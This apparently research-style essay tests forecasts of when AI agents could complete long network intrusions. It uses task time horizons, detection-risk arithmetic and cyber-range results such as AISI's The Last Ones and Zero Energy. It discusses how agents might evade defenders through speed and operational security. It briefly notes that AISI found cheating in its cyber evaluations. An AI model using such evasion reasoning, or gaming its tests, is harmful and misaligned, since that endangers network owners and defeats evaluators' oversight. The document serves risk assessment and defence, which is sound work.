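
Zhao proves that a logistic curve is compatible with a constant or rising hazard within each task whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the worked example, the 80% horizon is 39 minutes and the 50% horizon is 3.2 hours, a ratio of about one fifth, so we can't tell from the curve whether the agent's hazard rises or falls during a task.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information about how the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, starting again means repeating the risky early part, so two successes are as hard as one success at a task more than twice as long. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

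If the hazard is constant, the agent with a 3.2-hour horizon would succeed on both of two attempts at a 3.2-hour task 35% of the time. This would be 33% if the hazard falls as fast as the logistic curve allows, 43% if it rises in proportion to the time already spent, and 50% if the agent always solves half of such tasks and never solves the others. Telling these cases apart requires many repeated attempts.

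Zhao applied this test to METR's published results and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the older data, every estimate suggested a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only attempts started at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer data, this comparison was possible for five strong models, and it suggested a rising hazard for three of them.

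That result depends on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks in the newer data that people had been timed completing, the evidence for a rising hazard was no longer conclusive for any of the ten strongest models. The analysis also assumes that the range of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which the data cannot confirm.

A rising hazard could mean that an agent's mistakes build up as it works, or that longer tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest, even if their performance doesn't decline during an attempt. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao recommends giving agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated attempts at each. A cyber range would suit this test, because testers could end the task at different stages of an attack.

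Retrying helps an attacker only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. A 10% success rate on 40-hour operations might therefore mean that the agent nearly always succeeds at one operation in ten and nearly always fails at the rest.

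### Whether a rough ranking is enough

Defenders of time horizons reply that human solve time only has to rank tasks by difficulty on average. As long as success rates fall fairly steadily as human solve time rises, errors on individual tasks mostly cancel out, and a better model still gets a longer horizon. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" but still uses them.

The AIRTBench results partly support this. Dawson and colleagues give human times for 27 challenges. The rank correlation between a challenge's human time and the number of models that solved it is about −0.6, where −1 would mean that fewer models always solved the challenges that took people longer. So even these unreliable times, which probably include days of idleness, roughly rank the challenges by their difficulty for models. But the share of people who solved a challenge predicts the models' results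 better, with a correlation of about 0.8. METR's procedure doesn't use that share to set a task's length.

Even if errors in the estimated solve times cancel out on average, they distort the ends of the success curve more than the middle. If some of the tasks listed as 20 hours really take two, models will solve them, and success will seem to fall with length more slowly than it does. This matters for long operations because their predicted chance of success depends heavily on how steeply the curve falls.

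An hour of human time also doesn't mean the same thing in every kind of work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 office and professional computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. Compared with the benchmark's first version, the typical task takes a skilled person 48 times as long, about 1.6 hours, and takes agents about ten times as many steps.

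The time humans took on a job poorly predicted whether the agents would succeed. Agents often struggled with jobs that people found easy, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of them. METR estimates that Opus 4.5, an older model, has a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, which would suggest success on well over half of tasks this long.

The agents almost never completed the longest jobs, though they still earned high partial scores. They forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. These jobs are not hacking tasks, and the limit of 500 steps per attempt may explain some of the failures. But the pattern fits Ord's original suspicion that agents recover badly from earlier mistakes, which would be a serious weakness in an intrusion where each discovery determines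 the next step.

A ranking is enough to compare two models on the same tasks, but forecasting when models will manage real intrusions also requires a conversion rate between task times and intruders' working hours. This is because the threshold is based on intruders' working hours, while the horizon is based on other people's times on other tasks. If the people behind Lyptus's times work three times as fast as real intruders, a 40-hour intrusion corresponds to a 13-hour task in Lyptus's data, and the forecast moves from October 2027 to January 2027. If half of each recorded time was idle, the true horizon is half as long, and the forecast moves to spring 2028. Professional red teams could measure the conversion rate by timing the same people on test tasks and on real networks.

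## The case that timed tasks leave out what makes intrusions hard

Many security practitioners would distrust the forecast even if researchers had reliable human times for every test task and knew how many hours of work a real intrusion takes. An intruder works inside someone else's network, where people may be looking for intruders and one mistake can end the operation. These practitioners see this as the hard part, and the hours a person needs to solve a puzzle don't measure it.

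### What a timed task takes for granted

Anyone who attempts a timed task knows that it has a solution, but a real intruder doesn't know whether there is a way through the network or whether the data they want is there. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), a paper about an AI agent that ranked in the top ten of an industrial-security competition, adds that organisers write the puzzles beforehand, so nothing adapts while people work on them, and that wrong judgements have no real consequences.

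Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes attacking a company network as open-ended exploration "all while not getting caught". Some of the intruder's discoveries lead nowhere. CTFs rarely contain serious false leads or require much reconnaissance, partly because human competitors would find that boring. They also rarely include realistic monitoring, and Ghanem would probably want to check a model's ability to avoid monitoring first.

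The difficulty of a real target is also unknown in advance. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that a tester who plants a flaw knows roughly how hard the task is, while Irregular, which uses real systems for its FrontierCyber tests, has to guess. It bases the guess on factors such as how many people have already examined the software and how strong the defences are, then checks it against the models' results. Real systems also keep changing, so Irregular fixes the version of each one to keep scores comparable, which an intruder can't do.

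Heelan's agents wrote exploits in all six of his test scenarios, but he thinks those results are much weaker evidence about the rest of an intrusion. The agents could fail any number of times on a private copy of the software and keep only the exploit that worked. Moving through a network, keeping access and stealing data all require some searching in the real environment, where a wrong action may lead defenders to remove the agent and uncover the whole operation. An agent with more tokens can make more attempts at a puzzle, but it can't use them to try again on a network once the owners have detected the intrusion.

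AISI acknowledged in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that its cyber ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. It therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. In July, AISI listed the same gaps when it compared open and closed models. It has since tested models on a hardened network, but its time horizons come from self-contained tasks.

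The effect of these omitted factors on a forecast depends on how they make an intrusion harder. If they only add hours of work, the forecast dates move later. A chance of sudden failure is more serious, because even an agent that makes no technical mistakes can be caught, however long its horizon. And if an intrusion needs a skill that the timed tasks never use, the trend gives no information about that skill, which could be improving faster or slower than the horizon.

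### Stealth

Stealth adds a lot of waiting and some work. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that attackers deliberately do some things slowly to avoid looking suspicious, and may postpone a stage of the attack to avoid revealing a tool to defenders too early. A time horizon rightly excludes the waiting, but it also excludes the risk that builds up during that time.

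That risk comes partly from the number of defences. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual behaviour, and Lohn points out that a misstep at any of them could foil the attack. The risk also comes from the passage of time. *The 4th in the 5th* (2017), an essay from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, argues that an attacker can wait before breaking in, since one weak machine is enough, but that afterwards the defenders can wait, because they need only one trace of the intruder. Any action the intruder takes can lead to discovery, and an inactive intruder can still be found.

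To illustrate how quickly this adds up, suppose defenders have a 2% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour. This is a constant hazard rate, like the one in Ord's first model, except that the failure is getting caught rather than making a technical mistake. The chance of going unnoticed for *t* hours is then 0.98<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Hours inside the network | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|
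| 5.3 | 90% |
| 15.4 | 73% |
| 34.3 | 50% |
| 42.6 | 42% |
| 167 | 3% |

If the intruder has to stay hidden throughout, these percentages are upper limits on success. On the logistic curve, Claude Opus 4.6 had about a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour task. Working at human speed, it would have a 45% chance of going unnoticed for that long, so its chance of doing both would be about 4.5%. A later model that always completed the work at that speed would still succeed only 45% of the time. At this risk of detection, the 50% horizon for unnoticed intrusions at human speed could never exceed 34 hours, regardless of the trend on timed tasks.

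The 2% is probably high for a typical network. If the risk were constant, Mandiant's median of 14 days before detection would correspond to about 0.2% per calendar hour, and an intruder would have a 92% chance of going unnoticed for 42.6 hours. Mandiant's cases aren't representative of all intrusions, so the true average could be higher or lower. The risk must also vary a lot between a bank with a night shift of analysts and a small firm where nobody reads the logs.

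The risk of detection also varies from hour to hour. Recorded Future's essay describes espionage as long quiet periods broken by visits to collect new information, each of which risks exposing the intruder. If each visit carried a 2% risk of detection, a spy who collected once a week for a year would have a 35% chance of going unnoticed, though the visits might add up to a few days of labour. Two operations that take the same human working time can therefore have very different chances of detection.

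Stealth also seems to be partly a separate skill. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) scored eight models on completing security tasks and on doing so discreetly. No model did both in more than 54% of runs, although the instructions did not ask for discretion. Better technique may not remove all risk of detection, however. Lohn cites mathematical work on signal detection that sets limits on how aggressive an intruder can be while staying hidden.

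### Speed as a substitute for stealth

The table counts hours inside the network, and an agent may need far fewer of them than a person. Let *q* be the chance of detection per hour, *T* the hours the work would take a person, and *s* the number of times faster the agent works. Then

$$P_{\text{unnoticed}} = (1-q)^{T/s}$$

An agent working eight times as fast as a person would finish 42.6 hours of work in 5.3 hours. With the same 2% risk per hour, its chance of going unnoticed would be 90% instead of 42%. Its speed would also let it be less careful. At a 15% risk per hour, it would still go unnoticed 42% of the time, as often as the person. For an agent five times as fast as a person, the 34-hour limit would rise to about 171 hours of human work, slightly more than a working month.

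This works only for risk that builds up with time, such as the chance that an analyst looks through the logs that afternoon. If every action carries its own risk, an agent that takes the same actions faster runs the same total risk. Lohn adds that attackers may have to stay below certain speeds to avoid detection, and that defenders can impose delays, for example by holding large file transfers until a person approves them. A spy often can't hurry, because the information they want doesn't exist yet.

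Speed also helps extortionists because defenders take time to respond after they notice an intruder. If an alarm goes off the moment an intruder gets in but the defenders need three hours to act on it, a theft that takes one hour succeeds without any stealth. This may be why many criminals hurry, and the average breakout time of 29 minutes that CrowdStrike reports leaves defenders little time to respond. Lohn treats layered defences as partly a race, in which each layer gives defenders more time to find and expel the intruder. In such a race, AI helps the attacker if it speeds up the attack more than the response.

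### Defenders who change the network

The owners of a network choose how to arrange it and can rearrange it during an attack. Lohn gives the example of an intruder whose foothold becomes unreachable just when they want to use it. Defenders can also watch almost any part of the network openly, while the intruder has to learn about it quietly.

Defenders also have an advantage in computing power. An attacker's model has to run on the victim's machines or exchange data with a computer elsewhere, and defenders might notice either. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software, which a defender can easily scan for flaws but an intruder can't analyse on the spot or copy out without risking detection. This constraint probably matters less for the rest of the work, since an agent and a network mostly exchange short text. It doesn't apply to work done entirely outside the victim's network, such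 as looking for flaws in publicly available software.

According to Recorded Future's essay, ordinary maintenance is usually a bigger threat to an intruder's long-term access than security tools are. A company may disrupt an intrusion by accident when it replaces a machine the intruder controls or installs new monitoring. Operations that last months or years often run into such changes.

A changing network adds working time if the intruder can recover. If defenders expel an intruder halfway through a 40-hour operation and the intruder has to start again, the total rises to 60 hours, which delays Lyptus's forecast by only 0.58 doublings, or a little over three months. If the defenders also fix the weakness and recognise the intruder's tools, the operation may be over. Defenders who adapt are therefore mainly another source of sudden failure.

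They may also require avoiding traps set by defenders, a skill that puzzles don't exercise. Snehal Antani, head of the security company Horizon3, told Kantrowitz in *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps* that current models are "not good at all in networks that are actively fighting back". He said that in his company's research AI attackers opened decoy files and passwords 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert humans, and that the models often did so after remarking that the item might be a trap. He blames training on public puzzles and a tendency to commit too early to one path. Following up a tempting file is usually sensible in a CTF, because the author probably put it there as a clue.

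Horizon3 sponsored the interview, and Antani gives no details of the test, so his figures are weak evidence of how large the gap is. But Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* also reported that earlier models still struggled in open-ended or noisy environments, even as they got much better at well-defined expert problems. Newer models may cope better, since two of OpenAI's Astra models took over AISI's hardened network in December.

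### Operational security

Operational security is what an attacker does to avoid being noticed, identified or traced, and much of it happens outside the victim's network. The attacker needs servers and accounts that investigators can't link to them, and must maintain these throughout the operation. Timed tasks and AISI's ranges include none of this. The ranges start after the intruder has got in. Ghanem says this is because there are many ways to get access and AISI is more interested in what a model does with it.

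The preparation mostly adds working time. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the hacking team at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his team put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed it. That could mean weeks of study before and during an operation. AI might shorten this study a great deal, since much of it is reading and comparing information, but no published time horizon covers it.

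Hackers still risk being identified after an intrusion ends. According to Recorded Future's essay, a criminal who breaks US hacking law may have to remain unidentified for five years, until the time limit for prosecution passes. State hackers are seldom punished, but their operation can still fail later if the victim discovers the theft, works out which secrets were stolen, and changes its plans. A CTF ends when the model submits the right string, so the test records a success before any of this can happen.

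It isn't clear whether using AI makes an attacker easier or harder to identify. Lohn suggests that human operators might leave fewer clues and that many attackers using the same model could be hard to tell apart, but investigators would still have evidence from servers, motives and any intercepted messages. He also thinks states may hesitate to let an agent act alone, because it could misjudge which actions would provoke retaliation. Waiting for a person's approval would take away some of the speed that might otherwise make up for an agent's poor stealth.

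An attacker who uses a company's hosted model leaves another trail, because the company can see the requests. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that this evidence may shrink as attackers leave hosted models and as models get better at operational security. The relevant forecast for a cautious spy may therefore be the later one for open-weight models.

### Why attackers may not need all of this

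Many networks have nobody watching closely. Lohn observes that large organisations have staff monitoring their networks around the clock, which smaller ones can't afford without AI. TechTarget, a technology news site, points to overworked or under-skilled security teams and immature incident response plans. Even a team that notices an intruder may need approval before wiping a computer, and it can't keep shutting down systems the business depends on. Antani, despite his doubts about the models, says that half of the flaws on a US government list of known exploited vulnerabilities are still unpatched two months after the warning. Against organisations like these, the hourly risk could be close to zero for most of an intrusion, and AISI's undefended ranges would be a reasonable model of the target.

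Some attackers can also tolerate failure. Lohn argues that an attacker needs only one successful campaign, can pick whichever target has the worst defences, and loses little from a failed attempt unless it reveals their tools or servers. In the 42.6-hour example, an extortionist who attacked three organisations would have an 81% chance of going unnoticed in at least one, if the attempts were independent. But copies of the same model may set off the same alarm everywhere, and once one victim understands an attack, it can warn the others. A spy who has to stay inside one particular network may need to break in again after every eviction.

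Mistakes inside a single network don't always end an intrusion either. According to SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*, a commentary on the attack on Hugging Face, the agents kept going for days and took more than 17,000 actions, most of them unproductive. The columnist thinks this persistence was the main difference from a human attacker, who has to decide how long a target is worth the effort. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner argues that it is now outdated to think of AI-powered attacks as people using AI tools, because an autonomous system carried out an intrusion into a large AI platform from start to finish.

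Human hackers are noisy too. The experts in Antani's comparison opened more than a third of the decoys, and many human intruders get caught after doing serious damage. An agent's risk of detection should therefore be compared with a person's, and an agent that is somewhat noisier but several times faster could do better.

AI may also gain the skills it now lacks. Heelan suggests watching whether it can take over the work of the engineers who keep companies' live systems running, since they too can make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the main database. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated this work. If companies begin selling general-purpose models that do it reliably, he would expect the same models to manage many of the tasks inside a victim's network. He already thinks it would be odd if AI could automate programming and systems work but never this kind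 of hacking.

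## Whether agents complete long attacks on simulated networks

If success on timed tasks carries over to long attacks, a model that solves hacking puzzles lasting several hours should also get through much of an attack that would take an expert a few days. It should stall partway if errors build up with length, or if the puzzles leave out what makes an intrusion hard. Cyber ranges are the closest thing to a direct test. AISI has published results on three of them, and two other groups have tested models on long attack chains of their own.

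### Twenty hours of work in one chain

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack on it would take a person 20 hours. The steps run from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and each depends on earlier ones. Models start with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of a simulated network attack and never finished it. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three runs out of ten, the first model to do so. A month later AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten attempts, while AISI reported three in May.

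Ten runs are too few to rank these models. A model with a 45% chance of finishing each run would finish three or fewer of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The number of completed runs alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better, though it also finished a second range, which the older version never did.

The table uses the time horizons from AISI's and Lyptus's shorter tasks to predict these results. It applies the logistic curve to a 20-hour task, with the same slope as earlier, 0.6 per doubling.

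| Model | Horizon on short tasks | Predicted success at 20 hours | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 hours at 50%, with 2 million tokens | 17% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10.5 hours at 50%, with 10 million tokens | 36% | 0 of 5 |
| Leading models of April 2026 | 2 hours at 80%, with 2.5 million tokens | 35% | 3 of 10 (GPT-5.5), 6 of 10 (newer Mythos Preview) |
| The same models | 14 hours at 80%, with 50 million tokens | 75% | the same |

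The two older models did worse than predicted, even though the range allowed them many more tokens than the tests used to estimate their horizons. This is only weak evidence for the skeptics, because a model's repeated attempts at one task usually have the same result. The 15 failed runs on one network therefore provide little more evidence than two failed tasks. If the predictions were right and the two models' results were independent, both would fail a randomly chosen 20-hour task about half the time.

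The newer models finished about as often as their horizons implied, at a rate between the low and high predictions. So success on short tasks roughly predicted success on an attack that would take an expert about two and a half days on an undefended network. These runs can't show which success curve is right, because a constant hazard would give 11% and 73% for the same two horizons.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, rather than from specific training. If so, models that improve at long programming tasks should also improve at long attacks. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, from competing companies, reached the end of the range within weeks of each other, which fits that explanation.

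### What six out of ten implies about each step

Six completed runs out of ten on a chain of 32 steps implies a very high success rate on each step. If every step is equally hard and failing one ends the run, the success rate per step *s* satisfies

$$s^{32} = 0.6, \qquad s = 0.6^{1/32} \approx 0.984$$

The newer Mythos Preview would then succeed at 98.4% of steps. The first version, which finished three out of ten attempts, would succeed at 96.3%. The difference is about two percentage points per step, but the newer version finishes twice as often.

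The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for longer attacks. Twenty hours of expert work over 32 steps is about 38 minutes per step. At that rate, a 40-hour attack has 64 steps, and a model that succeeded on 98.4% of them would finish 36% of the time. A 167-hour attack, or one working month, has about 267 steps, and the same model would finish 1.4% of the time. To finish half the time, it would need to succeed on 99.74% of steps, so its failure rate per step would have to fall about sixfold.

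But the 98.4% is the chance of eventually getting through a step, including any mistakes the agent makes and then puts right. Let *a* be the chance that the agent succeeds at a step the first time, and *r* the share of its failures from which it recovers. Then

$$s = a + (1-a)\,r$$

An agent that succeeds the first time on 90% of steps and never recovers from a failure would finish the 32-step range 3% of the time, since 0.9 to the power 32 is about 0.03. If it recovered from half of its failures, it would finish 19% of the time. If it recovered from 84% of them, it would complete 98.4% of steps and finish the range 60% of the time. An agent could therefore reach 60% while making mistakes fairly often. Even an agent with a 50% chance on each try would complete 98.4% of steps if it could make six independent tries at each one.

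This weakens Peters's argument that hacking suits agents badly because one wrong step can ruin an attempt. On The Last Ones, a wrong step usually only wastes some tokens. But that also limits what we can conclude from the result about a real network, because the agent that needs six tries would make about thirty failed ones on its way to the end, and nothing on this range responds to them.

The assumption that all steps are equally hard is also wrong, as AISI's step counts show. If every step had the same success rate, the average number of steps a model completed would determine the expected share of its runs that finish. The third column of the next table gives that expected share for each model. The table includes the results reported earlier for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and for the American models that testers compared with it.

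| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Expected to finish if steps were equally hard | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 80% | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Every model finished less often than expected. Any one of these gaps could be chance (at the expected rate, Opus 4.6 would have failed all ten runs about 9% of the time), but chance is less likely to explain all of them. The likely reason is that failures cluster at a few hard steps well into the chain instead of spreading evenly along it. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 also fits this explanation.

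If so, progress on a long attack comes in jumps. A model that can't do a step gains nothing from retrying it, and a new model that can do it may get much further. This would help explain why models went in a few months from never finishing the range to finishing most runs, while the horizons on short tasks grew more steadily. It also makes the 36% and 1.4% above unreliable, since a longer operation might contain several steps the model can't do, or none.

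The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty. Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment and has only seven steps, but the first version of Mythos Preview never finished it. AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so this failure isn't evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished three of ten runs, which implies a success rate of 84% per step, against 98.4% for the same model on The Last Ones.

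The difference probably comes from how much work each step requires. Splitting each of Cooling Tower's steps into four would raise the success rate per step to about 96% without changing anything the model does. A rate per step can therefore help compare two models on one range, but it can't be applied to another range or to a real intrusion, which has no predefined steps.

### Chains from other testers

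Until recently AISI had only two ranges, so it couldn't tell how much its results depended on those particular networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) addresses this problem by building ranges automatically, joining existing exercises so that what an attacker gains on one machine helps them reach the next. Each exercise is built around one publicly known vulnerability. The paper reports 1,148 working ranges based on 287 different attack chains, and 5,541 recorded attempts, each labelled with its outcome.

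The main finding is that models often gained a first foothold but then failed to continue the attack from it. People who distrust timed tasks would predict this, because gaining the first foothold resembles a self-contained puzzle, while the later steps require keeping track of what earlier steps produced. Models did better when given more information about the task. Larger networks made them take more actions, a difficulty that doesn't arise in a puzzle on a single machine.

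*RangeFactory*'s chains are simpler than real intrusions. They run in a straight line through known vulnerabilities, while a real network also has dead ends and uncatalogued weaknesses. But *RangeFactory* has enough chains that the gap is unlikely to come from one unusual network, and the gap is a reason to expect full attacks to succeed less often than their first steps do.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a full attack, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, completed none of the scenarios. Irregular reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once. This isn't directly comparable with its 59% average, because one success in several attempts was enough to count a challenge as solved,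 but long scenarios still seem harder for the model.

With the usual slope of 0.6, a rise from 27% to 59% on the same tasks corresponds to about 2.3 doublings of the time horizon. That would take almost eleven months at AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, but GPT-6 Astra came only a few months after GPT-5.6 Sol. The slope on these scenarios could be steeper, which would mean fewer doublings. Still, GPT-5.3 Codex's zero and the two later scores suggest that models improved at least as fast on long scenarios in 2026 as on short tasks. If long chains required a separate skill that the trend didn't capture, one might have expected progress on them to lag.

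### A network with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones and Cooling Tower planted weaknesses that they knew led to the goal, a limitation that more runs cannot fix. AISI planted no such route in Zero Energy, its third range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and use an attack path on their own in a company network with an expert-reviewed security design.

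Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. According to Help Net Security, the network has separately managed corporate, management and research parts. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each computer that watches for malicious activity. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera a la prueba de ciberataque más difícil* reports, citing another outlet, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal.

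The models began on a machine connected to the network, without an account on the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the research part, which they proved by recovering a specific administrator credential. AISI gave them this objective but no hints or internet access.

| Model | Runs solved | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
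| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of reliability on this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only about one time in twenty. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, for the same reason that fifteen failures on The Last Ones were.

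The long office jobs in *OSWORLD 2.0* and Zhao's analysis both suggested that agents' mistakes might build up over a task, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run, and its median run lasted almost two days. Help Net Security quotes AISI's technical report, which describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they had learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An agent that works this way routinely recovers from wrong guesses, so its errors need not build up. However, the agents had one goal that didn't change, and an office job with new requests arriving partway through may be harder to keep track of.

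The older model's total failure is harder to interpret. The Last Ones gives a model credit for each step, so testers could see the average rise from 16 to 28.5 before models finished reliably. A network with no planted route has no list of steps to score, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have come close to the goal every time or made almost no progress. Because it scored zero and both Astra models scored perfectly, the range can't show how fast models were improving between them.

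### AISI's surprise

AISI wrongly forecast that Zero Energy would remain unsolved through 2026. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports AISI saying that models progressed faster in 2026 than it had forecast, even though it raised its forecasts throughout the year. Before April, no publicly released model had finished even The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra came out only five months later.

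AISI's testers see models before release and know their own ranges better than anyone, so their surprise is decent evidence that informed forecasters were underestimating how fast models were improving. It supports the researchers who think the published trends lag behind the models. But AISI's prediction was about the network it had designed, and the models attacked a slightly different one.

A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that should have been accessible only after they broke into external machines. Mathur reports that AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise" and will correct the error in the next version. That version will include one starting point outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the error helped the models.

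The error removes the first stage of the attack, so the result shows what a model can do once it is inside, as with The Last Ones. Many real intruders start with a stolen account, which is more than the Astra models had, so skipping this stage doesn't necessarily make the test easier than a real intrusion. But for a target that is hard to get into, the missing stage could be most of the work.

The mistake also makes it harder to decide what counts as solving a range. AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to examine how a run succeeded as well as whether it did. Designers can compare the model's path with a route they planted, but on Zero Energy they had nothing to compare it with. A path that exists only because someone misconfigured a router is a fault in the test, but real networks have many such faults and intruders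 use them.

### Easier and harder than a company's network

Several other conditions made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company network. The automatic defences ran, but no person or AI was watching the alarms, so the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI had to switch off some of Windows's built-in protection for stored credentials because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

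The goal was also narrow. Zero Energy ends before the later steps of a real intrusion. An extortionist who controls the research part of a network still has to find the valuable data, copy it out and perhaps disable the backups, and a spy has to keep access for months.

Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models couldn't look anything up online, and no person helped them. AISI said a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results, according to Help Net Security. Unlike most company networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services, but it also had no real users to make mistakes and no old, forgotten systems. Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

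He therefore concluded only that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. His conclusion seems about right for models without their safeguards, which is how AISI tested them. Someone using the public versions would have to get past OpenAI's restrictions first.

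### A result without a length

Zero Energy would be the best available check on the forecasts if we knew how long a person takes to complete it. The Last Ones has an estimated human time of 20 hours, but Help Net Security's account of the technical report gives none for Zero Energy. The coverage also reports the five months AISI spent building the network and the models' running times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours, but neither shows how long a person would take.

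Running time can't be converted into human time either. If agents work about five times as fast as people, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would correspond to 77 hours of human work and GPT-6 Astra's to 213, but both attacked the same network, which can have only one human solve time. Token counts have the same problem. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which is roughly 22 million tokens at its median run's price per token. Earlier models needed at least 30 million to finish The Last Ones, an easier network. GPT-6.2 Astra used fewer because it was a better model, so token counts depend on the model as much as on the task.

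Timing professional red teams on a copy of Zero Energy, from the same starting point, would show how long the intrusion takes humans. If they needed 40 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded at least 78% of the time on a working week's intrusion in November 2026, two years before the date Lyptus's figures give for 80% success. Part of that lead would come from the much larger token budget. If the red teams needed only ten hours, the lead would be much smaller, and most of the result would have been predictable from AISI's 14-hour horizon in April.

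## Whether agents succeed when defenders are watching

Nobody was responding to alarms on Zero Energy, so we can't infer from the Astra models' perfect record how they would do against a security team. Two groups have run tests closer to that situation. Irregular scores models on evasion tasks, and a team led by the Spanish security company Alias Robotics has set AI attackers against AI defenders on simulated networks.

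### One flat score among rising ones

In September 2026 Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The multi-stage scenarios are the full attacks in CyScenarioBench. The other scores come from Irregular's 22 short, well-defined challenges.

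Evasion means getting past the software and people that look for intruders. Irregular doesn't describe its evasion tasks, say how many there are, or give a margin of error. The tasks belong to a set of short challenges, so they are probably closer to getting past one defence once than to staying hidden for days.

Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It never failed at network attack simulation or exploitation, so the two challenges it never solved must both be about evasion. If every challenge counts equally, there are at least five evasion challenges, because with only four, two complete failures would keep the average at or below 50%. There are at most 20, because the other two categories have at least one each, so going from never solving a challenge to always solving it would raise the evasion score by at least five points. Astra gained only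 one point, so it can't have improved that much on any challenge unless it also got worse at others.

Saturation can't explain the flat score, since both models failed about half the time. But this is one comparison between two models from the same company, on perhaps a handful of tasks. Dawson and Wood's *StealthBench* also found models weak at working discreetly, but it measured eight models at a single point in time, so it can't show a trend either.

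The flat score matters for the projections because an intruder who must stay hidden has to succeed at two things:

$$P_{\text{success}} = P_{\text{work}} \times P_{\text{unnoticed}}$$

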